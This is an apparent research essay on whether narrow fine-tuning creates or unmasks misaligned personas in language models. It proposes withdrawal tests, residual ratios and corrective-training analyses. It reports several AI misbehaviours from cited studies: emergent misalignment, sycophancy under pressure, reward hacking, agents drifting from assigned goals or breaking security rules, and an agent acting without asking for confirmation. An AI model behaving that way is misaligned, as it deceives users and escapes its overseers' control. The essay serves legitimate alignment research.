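*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a task, for a given model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with the model's help. This definition does not depend on any particular training method, so the program may contain a compressed prompt, compressed training data or adapter weights. A program of 4,358 bits brought the pre-trained Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, while the pre-trained models in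 the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so every measured length is an upper limit on the task's complexity.

The same measurements suggest that the number of bits needed reflects how accessible an ability is. The pre-trained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Post-training had included the GSM8K training problems, which may explain part of the drop. But the pre-trained model could already do well with a long enough program, so a high bit count did not mean the ability was absent.

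### Whether few bits imply a latent disposition

The first difficulty with a disposition is that EDL measures information about the training task. GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code. If each example had 108 tokens, the average in Nadaf's code dataset, and the loss during the first pass averaged only 0.1 nats per token above its final level, the EDL would be about 93,000 bits. Almost all of that information would be about how to write such code. The educational dataset would give a similar figure, even though training on it did not produce the misalignment.

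Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on documents about villainy and found that information about villains does not necessarily make a model act like one. Loss can also improve without a matching gain in capabilities. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions made a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model much better at reasoning. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse, although their loss on held-out examples improved.

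The loss on misaligned answers to unrelated questions measures the response, as the log-probability margin does, rather than the dose, because the model never trains on those answers.

The narrow measure may still be a usable proxy in some cases. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried different learning schedules to find a run that learned the narrow task equally well with less broad misalignment, but found no strong example. If that holds generally, the amount of information a model absorbs about bad advice would at least rise and fall with the broad effect.

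Suppose an experimenter could isolate the bits that concern the disposition, and there were few of them. That could mean that the model already carried it, or that the disposition is very simple. Replying "teapot" to every question takes only a line of code, so a model could learn it from very few bits without ever having had a teapot persona. Vergara-Browne and colleagues separate the two possibilities by defining the information a model contains about a task as

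complexity without the model − complexity with the model.

We could conclude that the model supplies much of what the task needs only if the shortest program that does the task without a pre-trained model were much longer than the shortest one that uses the model. The researchers could not measure the first length because they would have had to find the shortest program that works without a pre-trained model.

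A new disposition may also take few bits to specify because its parts are familiar. If a model knows 1,000 character traits and 1,000 groups of people, there are a million possible pairings. Picking out one, such as sarcasm towards beekeepers, takes about 20 bits, even if no text has ever combined the two. Selecting an existing character that started at odds of one to a million would also take about 20 bits, so the count is the same whether training assembled the disposition or uncovered it.

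A low count limits what training can have contributed. Twenty bits can store only two or three letters of plain text, far too little to describe a villain's way of talking and goals, so that information must already have been in the model. A low count is therefore good evidence that training did not create the disposition from nothing, but it leaves open whether these pieces already formed a character that the model was inclined to adopt.

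*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates elicitation from creation without counting bits. Its criterion is whether training makes already accessible behaviours more likely or expands the set that the model can reach. The difficulty is then deciding what counts as accessible, since a model that can combine traits freely could already reach a huge number of characters that it has never played.

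Examining the original model directly avoids some of these problems. The reckless-speaker directions that Nadaf found exist in that model no matter how many examples or bits it takes to activate them. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found that the model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This suggests that the model's prior state shapes the result, but not that the model already contained a complete misaligned character.

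### Format and training method

Some of the first bits a model absorbs may concern only the format. Donoway and colleagues show that a model can quickly learn the layout of an answer, which produces an early burst of EDL before the model has learned anything about the task. They recommend scoring only the part of each output that contains the answer, or teaching the format first.

The results of Morris and colleagues show how much this could matter. The untrained Qwen model scored 76% in their main experiment, but 88.2% on the same benchmark in other results they quote, which used a different testing set-up. So a large part of the rise to 91% may be due to how the model presents its answers. They suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training changed only its style, for instance by making its answers longer.

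With dispositions, the answer is harder to separate from its format, because malice or flattery may run through every sentence. Length alone can mislead. *An Emergent Mirage* traced most of the seemingly instant return to good behaviour to differences in response length. An experimenter can reduce the problem by first training the model on harmless answers with the same length and layout, then measuring the EDL of the bad ones. As a further check, the experimenter could shuffle the bad answers among the questions. This would break the link between question and advice but keep the tone, so any remaining EDL would reflect general style.

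The training method can change the EDL by a large factor even when the data and the starting model are the same. With a lower learning rate, the loss stays high for longer, so each example adds more to the sum. Larger batches have a similar effect, because each example in a batch contributes the loss the model had before the update. In the first worked case, learning from one example at a time gave 3.3 bits. If the model updated only after each batch of 64, the first batch alone would add 64 × 1.9 nats, or about 175 bits. A latent persona could therefore appear to need a large dose only because the experimenter trained in large batches. Comparisons of EDL are meaningful only when the training method is fixed, and Donoway and colleagues have so far developed the measure only for supervised fine-tuning.

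### A control with no precedent

These problems make a bit count hard to interpret by itself. An experimenter could compare it with the count for a control disposition that is equally simple but has no precedent in the pre-training text. No study has yet run this comparison.

The control could be an adviser who always prefers the option that comes second in alphabetical order and distrusts anything made of wood. Each part is familiar, but the combination is unlikely to exist in any text. The experimenter could check for precedents by using a model such as Olmo3 and searching its public training data. After the same harmless training in the format, one copy of the model would learn to give reckless advice and another to give the control adviser's advice. The subject area, answer length, batch size and learning rate would be the same for both. The experimenter would then compare how many bits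 each copy had absorbed when its behaviour reached the same frequency in new subject areas.

If the reckless adviser needed 10 bits and the control 1,000, pre-training probably gave the reckless one a head start beyond what familiar parts alone could provide. If both needed about 10, the low count would not be evidence of a latent persona. The main weakness of this comparison is that it relies on the two being "equally simple", and descriptions of the same length in English may differ greatly in difficulty for a model. The experimenter would therefore need several controls.

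The experiment could also test whether a model trained on one trait shows others as well. A model trained only on the alphabetical preference should not start to distrust wood, because nothing it has read connects the two. If a model trained on reckless medical advice also shows a wish for power, the link must come from somewhere other than the medical examples. This test does not require measuring information in bits, though the link could come from the meaning of the traits rather than from a stored character.

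Synthetic training worlds would allow tighter control over precedents. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in two such worlds, where narrow training on misaligned answers caused misalignment on other tasks, in patterns like those seen in language models. A single direction in the model's internal activity could induce the misalignment and partly reverse it. Experimenters could include a character in one model's early training and leave it out of another's, then compare how many bits of information each model needs to adopt that character. Models with capabilities hidden behind a password, like those trained by Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), could supply another reference point.

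The control may well turn out to be as cheap as the persona, as Llama's response to the swapped sentiment labels suggests.

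## What remains when the exposure ends

If the simple proposal is right, an unmasked persona should recede when the exposure ends. But an exposure is often hard to end completely, because text from it can stay in a conversation, a notes file or a code repository long after the pressure or the bad advice has stopped.

### Withdrawal by storage place

A language model keeps no record of its own between answers. Earlier events can affect an answer only through the weights or through text that the surrounding software puts in the prompt.

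| Storage place | How to withdraw the exposure | Result to expect whatever the disposition's origin |
|---|---|---|
| Current context | Start a new conversation, or delete the relevant turns | Behaviour returns to baseline |
| Saved memories and self-description files | Restore the files from a copy made before the exposure | Behaviour returns to baseline, if no other text from the exposure remains |
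| Weights, with a separate adapter | Detach the adapter | Behaviour returns to baseline |
| Weights, after full fine-tuning | Stop training | The shift stays |

If an experimenter clears the context of a model without saved memory, the model receives exactly the same input as before the exposure. Its behavior therefore has to return to baseline, apart from random variation, whether the conversation drew out an old persona or assembled a new one. After full fine-tuning, the change has to persist because the weights stay changed, so retesting the model a month later measures only random variation.

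An adapter gives the experimenter finer control, since the model can be run on W + sBA while s is lowered from 1 to 0 in steps. If every test starts with an empty context, raising s again must give the same curve, because nothing records the earlier settings. The two curves can differ only if text carries over from one setting to the next.

Withdrawing an exposure is more informative when some trace of it remains. Suppose an experimenter steers a model for ten turns, switches the steering off and continues the conversation. If the behaviour persists, the experimenter can delete the ten turns and ask again. If the behaviour then returned to baseline, that would mean the model's own earlier text was sustaining it, which is the kind of feedback Model 3 requires.

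### The residual ratio

The *residual ratio* expresses how much of a shift is left:

residual ratio = (behaviour after withdrawal − baseline) / (behaviour at the end of exposure − baseline).

It is 0 if the behaviour returns fully to baseline, 1 if withdrawal changes nothing, and negative if the behaviour overshoots the baseline.

The ratio of the remaining shift to the original shift depends on the scale. If the misalignment rate rises from 1% to 90% during the exposure and falls to 10% afterwards, the ratio is 0.10 in percentage points but 0.35 in log-odds. The ratio is also unstable when the original shift is small, because any measurement error is divided by a number close to zero.

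In a worked example from *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026), an AI agent reads a description of its own character before every task. The original description called for careful answers that acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that called for concise, decisive answers with few caveats. The agent then interacted repeatedly with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it decided which of these interactions to save as memories. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories.

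OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini produced the answers, and the larger gpt-4.1 scored how strongly they showed the decisive style. The average score was 2.0 at baseline, 7.0 with the new description and the memories, and 5.4 after Tallam restored the description. The residual ratio is therefore

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

About two-thirds of the shift remained. On the judge's other scales, the ratios for the same answers were 0.65 for preferring immediate action and 0.94 for both thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty.

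Tallam presents the experiment as preliminary. It used five tasks, such as deciding whether to pay a suspicious invoice or release an urgent software fix, and one model wrote all the answers. Another model from the same company judged them and may have favoured or penalised some styles.

A larger problem for the created-or-unmasked question is that the exposure had not fully ended. The agent still had saved memories recording that its users liked fast, confident answers, and it is meant to act on its memories. Unlike a drug, these memories do not wash out. Clearing them as well would not have made the test more informative because, as Tallam points out in planning a larger study, the model would then receive exactly the same input as at baseline and return to baseline by construction.

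A more useful control, which Tallam plans to include in the larger study, would give the agent memories of the same length on a neutral subject. A second control would let the agent collect memories from the same impatient users while it still had the careful description. If those memories also raised the score to 5.4, the temporary change of description would have had no lasting effect.

Tallam's follow-up pilot used ten tasks and two models, gpt-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and measured how far each answer lay from the baseline answer to the same task. The ratios were 0.78 and 0.80 when Tallam compared meanings, and 0.92 and 0.95 when counting changed characters. But the "memory" was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers that the agent had not written. Once Tallam restored the original description, the prompt contained nothing that the decisive description could have affected,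 so the remaining distance cannot be a trace of it.

The questions and answers were brief and may have encouraged brief replies, which probably explains much of the distance. Replies from gpt-4o-mini averaged 1,580 characters at baseline and 575 after the restoration. The distance also has no direction, so any change in the replies counts as a residual shift, even one unrelated to decisiveness.

Whether the disposition in the first experiment was new depends on what counts as the agent. The weights of gpt-4.1-mini never changed, and the new description alone raised the score to 7.0, so the model could already answer decisively. But if the agent includes its files, it acquired a new tendency to act decisively under a description that asked for care. On Lewis's account, the memories are part of the agent's intrinsic make-up but not the model's.

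### When the pressure stops but the conversation stays

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) reports the most systematic withdrawal test within a conversation. A simulated user insisted more and more strongly on a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then asked the model to ignore the earlier pressure and answer from factual knowledge. Shnaidman compared the probability of that wrong answer with its probability in a conversation without pressure. The experiment covered seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 500 questions each from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and the harder MMLU-Pro.

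The average probabilities for four of the models give these residual ratios after the request to ignore the pressure:

| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.34 | 0.80 |

Qwen2.5-7B recovered almost completely on one test but kept nearly a third of the shift on MMLU-Pro, although the exposure and the withdrawal were the same. A likely reason is that the model has less knowledge relevant to the MMLU-Pro questions, and so less evidence to weigh against the user's claim. The ratio here seems to reflect the strength of that competing evidence. It would be odd to conclude that the same pressure unmasked a disposition on one test and created one on the other.

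Stronger wording did not help much. Shnaidman counted a model as recovered on a test only if its answers were close to the pressure-free ones on five measures. Of 14 combinations of model and test, two recovered after the request to ignore the pressure, two after the user admitted being wrong, and two after a system message, which normally carries more authority. Asking the model to check its own answer worked in three. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary worked in 11, and deleting it necessarily worked in all 14.

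For five of the combinations with large residual shifts, Shnaidman also removed the pressure in stages. With the whole conversation intact, the probability of the wrong answer was 0.462 above its pressure-free level. Deleting the most insistent turn reduced this excess to 0.408, deleting the moderately insistent turns as well reduced it to 0.278, and deleting all the pressure reduced it to 0.001. Model 1 predicts this kind of stepwise return. The mildest pressure alone accounted for 60% of the effect, which fits the discount for later evidence in Bigelow and colleagues' formula.

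Several controls suggest that the content of the pressure mattered. Neutral conversations of the same length had almost no effect. When Shnaidman shuffled the letters of the answer options, the models still favoured the wrong answer's text, not its old letter. But the conversations also contained the models' own replies, many of which presumably agreed with the user, so Shnaidman could not separate the influence of the user's claims from a tendency to stay consistent with earlier replies. Replacing those replies with neutral ones while keeping the user's turns would help to distinguish the two.

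### Drift in long sessions

Most research on long sessions measures how far behaviour moves without removing the exposure. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, come closer to a withdrawal test. They collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, and in 42 of them the software had shortened the conversation at least once. At several points in a session, they copied the conversation so far, used the copy to ask the agent an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so that the test wouldn't influence the rest of the session.

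A judge scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how much they sounded like a standard AI assistant, which typically denies having favourites. For comparison, the researchers gave the same models meaningless filler text of the same length. They tested one session on 23 models, and the real conversation lowered the score by at least 0.30 points in 17 of them. This is a change of manner and does not show that the models became harmful.

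The shift came early and did not keep growing. It was 0.68 points at the first turn in Claude Sonnet 4.5, while in Sonnet 4.6 it was 0.04 points at turn 5 and 0.68 by turn 25. Conversations from other sessions and shuffled pieces of real ones had similar effects. The models therefore seem to have been responding to coding text in general, with no sign of a character that built up over hours of work.

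*Compaction*, in which software replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary, did not reliably restore the models' usual manner. Ding and colleagues compared four Anthropic models before and after five compactions. The shift grew about as often as it shrank, and no model returned to baseline all five times. The contrast with Shnaidman's neutral summaries suggests that a summary's content matters. Shnaidman's summaries left out the user's insistence, whereas a compaction is meant to preserve the work in progress. Coding text was enough to produce the shift.

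A short exchange reminding the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences worked much better. For Sonnet 4.5, it raised the score from 0.83 to 3.00, and the score stayed there through 20 further turns. The score with filler text was 1.47, so the residual ratio is −2.4. The reminder pushed the model well past baseline, partly by supplying the answer to questions about favourites. Ding and colleagues note that it also raised the scores of models that had not drifted.

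*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked an internal direction associated with the Assistant character in three open models. Conversations about therapy and philosophy often moved the models away from that character. Some writing conversations started further from it and moved back towards it, even though the earlier turns were still in the context. Later text can evidently outweigh earlier text, so a return to baseline in a long conversation may reflect a change of subject.

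Coding conversations stayed stable in that work, which appears to conflict with Ding and colleagues' results. The two studies used different measures, and differences between the models may also matter. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model in both studies, showed practically no shift in Ding and colleagues' coding session either.

A model can also appear to recover because the software has removed the exposure from its context. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) describes an experiment in which gpt-4o-mini repeatedly continued its own text, receiving only the last 12,000 characters at each step. At step 15, the researchers inserted a passage of about 6,000 characters that went in a different direction. In most runs the text later returned to its usual kind, and even large insertions caused a lasting change only about 15% of the time. But the software had dropped the inserted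 passage from the context within 10 to 15 steps. When the software kept all the text, an insertion of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 tokens caused a lasting change in about half the runs. Experimenters testing for recovery should therefore record exactly what text the model receives at each test.

### Agents that keep pursuing an old goal

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested whether a goal can persist through a record of past actions alone. In a simulated stock-trading task, they told models to maximise profit while messages urged them to invest in low-emission companies. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted towards those companies, but the newer models did not. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini, with its full record in their context and the messages still arriving.

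Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued GPT-4o-mini's drift, although neither had drifted when working from the start. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to maximising profit. The exposure never stopped in this test, so these two models recovered despite it. The continued drift shows that a model can adopt a tendency from a record of decisions it never made. A drifted agent's transcript may therefore be weak evidence about the model that produced it.

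In another test, Menon and colleagues did withdraw the original instruction. After the agent had spent 15 steps maximising profit, they rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions but left the record of earlier steps in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. The version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models. As in Tallam's experiment, restoring or replacing the visible instruction did not redirect every agent.

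Some of the drift was in the agent's portfolio, outside both the model and its prompt. In a test where the goal changed from low emissions to profit, many models spent new money on profitable shares but kept the low-emission shares they already held. Menon and colleagues counted those holdings as drift because the instructions required the agent to use its whole budget. An experimenter could separate the effect of old purchases from that of current choices by returning the portfolio to its starting state. If the agent then invested correctly, the residual shift would lie in the old purchases. GPT-5-mini followed the goal perfectly only when the prompt made clear that the budget included existing shares.

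*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that completed 12 coding tasks under a fixed rule while comments in the code argued against it. One rule told agents to save time by skipping a repeated security check. When the comments favoured the check, GPT-5 mini went from no intentional violations to violating the rule in every run by the ninth task. The comments stayed in the code throughout, so the experiment did not measure whether agents would follow the rule again if the comments were removed.

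The direction of the drift is more informative than its growth. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke rules that conflicted with security or privacy, but seldom broke rules that protected them. This suggests that the comments brought out preferences the models already had from training, though comments about security may simply have contained better reasons. The researchers could add a withdrawal test by deleting the comments after the sixth task. One group of agents would keep its conversation, another would start a new conversation with the code it had already written, and a third would start with both the conversation and the code restored.

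### Notes that outlast the work

Agents can also pass a shift on to later sessions in writing. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Imas, Hall and Nguyen had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro summarise a technical document. A manager accepted the work quickly in half of the 3,680 sessions, and in the other half rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong. The models then answered a survey about their political attitudes on a scale from 1 to 7.

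Models that had done the grinding work expressed less faith in the system's legitimacy, by about 2–5% of the scale. In a follow-up of 320 sessions, agents wrote a short note for a future instance of themselves, and new agents read the notes before doing the light version of the work. The new agents that read notes from grinding sessions expressed more radical attitudes on average than those that read notes from light sessions. The notes rarely mentioned politics but usually described the working conditions.

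In the follow-up, the researchers removed the grinding work but kept the written notes about it. Comparing these with notes from light work is a good control because both groups read similar notes. Without any notes, new agents would necessarily have started from baseline. The original shift was only about 0.1 to 0.3 points, so an error of 0.1 points in the follow-up could change a residual ratio by a third or more. Some of the models' writing also showed that they suspected a test.

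A commenter on the essay argued that the models had recognised a familiar figure, the frustrated worker, and completed the pattern. If so, the notes would cue the same persona again. This is plausible, but the carryover of attitudes does not establish it, since a note could equally pass on a conclusion that the first agent had newly reached. Giving a grinding note to a model from another company would test whether the text alone is enough. If the note changed both models alike, its effect would not depend on its author's particular history.

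An agent may write such material into files that it loads in every conversation. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) gives an example with OpenClaw, a personal agent running on the model MiniMax M2.7. Over 24 rounds of ordinary office requests, the agent increasingly acted without asking for confirmation, and it saved this habit in its protected files. The user's last message asked it to carry the behaviour over to similar tasks, so the agent was partly following instructions. Ending that conversation would remove very little of the exposure, because the next one would begin with the changed files.

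### A procedure for withdrawal tests

Before the exposure, an experimenter should copy everything it could alter: the weights, the memories, the self-description and any code, accounts or documents that the agent can change. Repeated tests at this stage show how much the results vary by chance.

Long contexts can change behaviour by themselves, so an unexposed group should do neutral work of the same length and save the same amount of text. That group's results can then replace the fixed baseline in the ratio. Suppose the exposed group's score goes from 2 to 7 and falls to 5 after withdrawal, while the unexposed group's goes from 2 to 3 and stays there. The simple ratio is (5 − 2)/(7 − 2), or 0.60. The corrected ratio is (5 − 3)/(7 − 3), or 0.50.

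At the end of the exposure, the experimenter makes several copies of the agent and removes one store from each: the conversation, the memories, the self-description or the changed surroundings. Other copies should lose several stores at once, because two stores can each sustain the same behaviour on their own. In Tallam's results, the decisive style scored 7.0 with the new description alone, so deleting only the memories would have left a ratio of 1.0 and made them look irrelevant, even though the memories alone kept the score at 5.4.

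Each copy then continues with neutral work. At set intervals, counted in turns, sessions or training steps, the experimenter retests a fresh duplicate of the copy so that the test questions do not add to the copy's own context. Several retests can distinguish a slow decline from a stable residual shift if the experimenter also logs which parts of the exposure remain in the context.

Every retest should include both ordinary questions and questions that resemble the exposure. For Tallam's agent, the questions that resemble the exposure might come from a user in a hurry. For a model fine-tuned on insecure code, they might require an answer in code, since such a model can show almost no misalignment in ordinary chat and still show it when asked for code. The unexposed group should get the same questions, because a hurried user may make any agent more decisive.

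The experimenter should restore everything in one copy, including the weights. Its ratio should then be zero, apart from chance variation. If it isn't, the experimenter has missed a store or the company running the model has changed it during the experiment, and the ratios from the other copies can't be trusted either.

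## What corrective training removes and what it leaves

Full fine-tuning alters a model's weights, and they stay altered after the exposure ends, so a developer who wants to reverse the shift has to restore an earlier copy of the model or train against the shift. According to the simple proposal, a shift that disappears after a little corrective training came from a latent persona. This idea comes mainly from one experiment by OpenAI.

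### The 35-step recovery

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that further training on good data nearly eliminated misalignment in a GPT-4o that had become misaligned from training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Training on secure code for 35 steps reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5% in the same number of steps. Each step used four examples, or about 140 in total, although the paper also gives totals of 120 and 200.

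The correction can plausibly be read as switching off a persona. If 6,000 examples had built a malicious character gradually, 140 would probably not be enough to remove it. Correct health advice also contains nothing that could teach a model to write safer code. The researchers think the bad data had strengthened characters from pre-training. If so, a few good answers could make those characters unlikely again. After the correction, the model corrected with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one corrected with secure code. The broad misalignment could therefore almost disappear while more of the narrow habit remained.

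But the contrast between 6,000 and 140 may be misleading, because the researchers used 6,000 bad examples when fewer may have been enough. The health advice was also closer to the test than it seems, since ten of the 44 test questions were about health. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. The researchers claim only that this kind of misalignment is easy to reverse.

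### Repeated cycles and the length of answers

If training on good data switches a persona off, training on bad data should be able to switch it back on. *An Emergent Mirage* tested this by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three phases, in the order bad, good, bad or good, bad, good. The bad data were 6,000 answers giving risky financial advice, and the good data were safe answers to the same questions, written by GPT-4o.

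Forty safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and a second round of risky advice failed to bring it back. At first this looked like strong hysteresis, as if the correction had made the model immune. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again. In their summary, they add that the rapid recovery also largely disappeared, but in the detailed results they mainly discuss the lost immunity and still describe a return to good behaviour.

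The paper does not establish why length mattered. Longer answers contain more tokens, so 40 safe examples may have been a larger dose than 40 risky ones. Or the model may have learned to give good advice in long answers and bad advice in short ones. If it then kept answering the test questions at length, the bad habit would have remained without showing up in the tests. The evidence comes from one model and mainly from one dataset, with 400 sampled answers at each test, but it casts doubt on any comparison in which the good and bad data differ in form.

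Format can matter as much as length. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote several harmful datasets in a new format while keeping their content. For example, they turned bad medical advice about donating blood into a coding task about who is eligible to donate. The change of format alone reduced emergent misalignment by 52.5% on average, so the format of corrective data may well affect how much it repairs.

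Other re-alignment experiments have only partly controlled for form. OpenAI's secure and insecure code answered the same requests, so the task and format matched, but the lengths may not have. The health advice OpenAI used differed from the insecure code in subject, format and probably length. Dubiński and colleagues corrected models trained on insecure code with ordinary chat, which introduced good behaviour and conversational form at the same time.

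### Rebound and driving forces

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) offer a general explanation for fast reversal. Their *alignment score*, S, is the probability that a model's answer counts as aligned, averaged over prompts. They derive how S changes with each small step of fine-tuning and divide the change into a *driving force* that comes from the training data and a *rebound force* that depends on what the model already does.

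The full theory follows an answer token by token and allows training on one prompt to affect others. In the simplest case, with one prompt and one-word answers, it reduces to

change in S = η × S(1 − S) × (rebound + drive),

rebound = (1 − S)c₋ − Sc₊.

Here η is the learning rate. The quantity c₊ is the chance that two aligned answers drawn at random from the model are identical, and c₋ is the corresponding chance for misaligned answers. A high c₊ means the model has a narrow range of aligned answers. The drive measures how much better the training data match the model's aligned answers than its misaligned ones. It is positive for good data and negative for bad data.

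Suppose c₊ and c₋ are both 0.5, and the drive is 0.5 for good data and −0.5 for bad data. The last two columns of the table give the sum of the two forces, which is proportional to the change in log-odds because the factor S(1 − S) drops out on that scale.

| Aligned answers, S | Rebound | Total with good data | Total with bad data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.40 | +0.90 | −0.10 |
| 50% | 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
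| 90% | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.90 |

In effect, the model learns most from the examples it predicts worst. When 90% of its answers are aligned, a bad example moves it nine times as far as a good one, and the ratio reverses when only 10% are aligned. This rebound force acts only during training, because the weights don't change at other times. It arises because raising the probability of one answer lowers the probability of the others, and the most common answers lose the most.

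In Model 1, every example shifted the log-odds by the same amount, so recovery took longer after 300 bad examples than after 200. Here, bad examples have less effect as the model learns to predict them. Once the model is strongly misaligned, ten times as much bad training lowers the log-odds by only about another 2.3, while the first good examples have nearly their full effect. A model could therefore recover from 6,000 bad examples after 140 good ones, whether or not it had a persona to switch off.

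Huang and colleagues tested the theory on base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, which they first taught to follow instructions. In one experiment they trained the models on safe answers for various numbers of steps and then on unsafe ones. In another they used misaligned answers and then benign ones. In both experiments the models quickly returned to their starting level, regardless of how long the first stage had lasted.

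The theory also predicts that narrow training is easier to reverse, because a narrow range of answers makes c₊ larger. Huang and colleagues prepared four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed template to many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when they started from the same safety rate. This also happened when the second stage used general instructions unrelated to safety. Insecure code is also a narrow dataset, so the misalignment it causes may be easy to reverse for the same reason.

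The researchers present these results only as consistent with the theory, because they could not measure the forces directly in models of this size. The theory also assumes fairly limited fine-tuning. The safe answers came from Qwen3-8B and the unsafe ones from a separate dataset, BeaverTails, so differences in length or style may have contributed to the speed of reversal.

### Elasticity

The elasticity theory in *Language Models Resist Alignment* explains the same fragility by the amount of data behind each behaviour. In this theory, a model is a compressed record of everything it has trained on, and a small amount of new training worsens its fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size, much as a stiff spring stretches less than a weak one under the same load. If pre-training used 1,000 times as much text as alignment, the fit to the alignment data would worsen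 about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pre-training data.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models given more examples in the first round started with higher scores for positive or safe output, which fell faster at first and then more slowly. The early fall was also faster in larger models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pre-training.

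This result and Huang and colleagues' finding that the length of the first stage made no difference to how soon a model returned to its starting level can both hold. If two models reach that level after the same number of examples, the one that was further from it must have moved faster.

Elasticity pulls a model back towards its pre-training, while the rebound force opposes whatever the model currently does most, good or bad. Elasticity is a less natural explanation for GPT-4o's recovery, because the model returned to the Assistant character that post-training had given it.

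Neither theory covers where a behaviour came from. If almost any recent, narrow training reverses quickly, the quick recovery of a misaligned model is evidence of a shallow change, but not much evidence for or against a latent persona. This argument has a gap, because pre-training data contains plenty of positive and negative reviews, and plenty of safe and unsafe answers, so every behaviour in these experiments had a precedent. The experiments do not show that a disposition without any precedent would disappear as fast. Speed would count as evidence of unmasking only if someone showed that such a disposition is slower to reverse under the same conditions.

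### Why some shifts persist

Resistance to correction has several possible causes as well. A model trained on harmful data about one subject can learn to be misaligned in general or to misbehave only on that subject. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) compares these two solutions. Models usually learn the general one, but they can learn the narrow one if training adds a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The general solution fits the training data more closely, withstands perturbations better and has more influence on the model's predictions of pre-training text.

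General misalignment might therefore be harder to remove than a narrow bad habit. But stability in the finished weights doesn't show an older origin, because training can also build new structures that are stable, such as the general circuit in grokking. The influence on pre-training text is better evidence, since it suggests that the direction already mattered for material the model had learned earlier, but even that would only show an ability to represent malicious people. Stability is also compatible with OpenAI's 35-step recovery, because a solution can withstand small disturbances and still be undone by training aimed against it.

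Some further training can strengthen a bad disposition. *Consistency training* trains a model to give consistent answers, for instance by sampling three answers to a question and training on the one in which the model is most confident. It needs no human labels, so it is easy to add to post-training. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven such methods to open models that they had first fine-tuned to misbehave in one of four ways.

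Consistency training reduced emergent misalignment in 72% of runs and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 63%. But it reduced sycophancy, here meaning confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, in only 25% of runs. It usually made sycophancy worse, so the entrenchment in the paper's title applies to that behaviour.

Training a model to agree with itself tended to strengthen sycophancy and weaken reward hacking. Africa and Mani suggest that this is because sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, which the training would reinforce, whereas reward hacking took many forms, which it would break up. How uniform a behaviour is has no obvious connection with its origin. Flatterers and villains are both common in pre-training text, and fine-tuning had brought out both behaviours.

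In their control experiment, they trained models on the models' own single most likely answers, without comparing or selecting any. Emergent misalignment fell in 80% of these runs, though by only 0.8 percentage points on average. Some decline can therefore happen without any good examples from outside. The 80% figure makes the effect look larger than it was because it counts any decrease, however small.

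Average compliance on a test of harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Training can thus reduce the misalignment an experimenter is tracking while weakening the model's refusals.

What corrective training leaves behind depends as much on the method as on the behaviour. *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, by He, Jiang and colleagues, compares several methods on the same misaligned model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, with the number of prompts and updates matched. Training on insecure code had made 29.5% of the model's answers to the standard questions misaligned. Supervised fine-tuning on safe answers reduced this to 3.62%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 0.75%. A variant that also made the model practise recovering from half-finished misaligned answers reduced it to zero. The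 disposition had the same origin each time, so the differences in what remained must be due to the methods.

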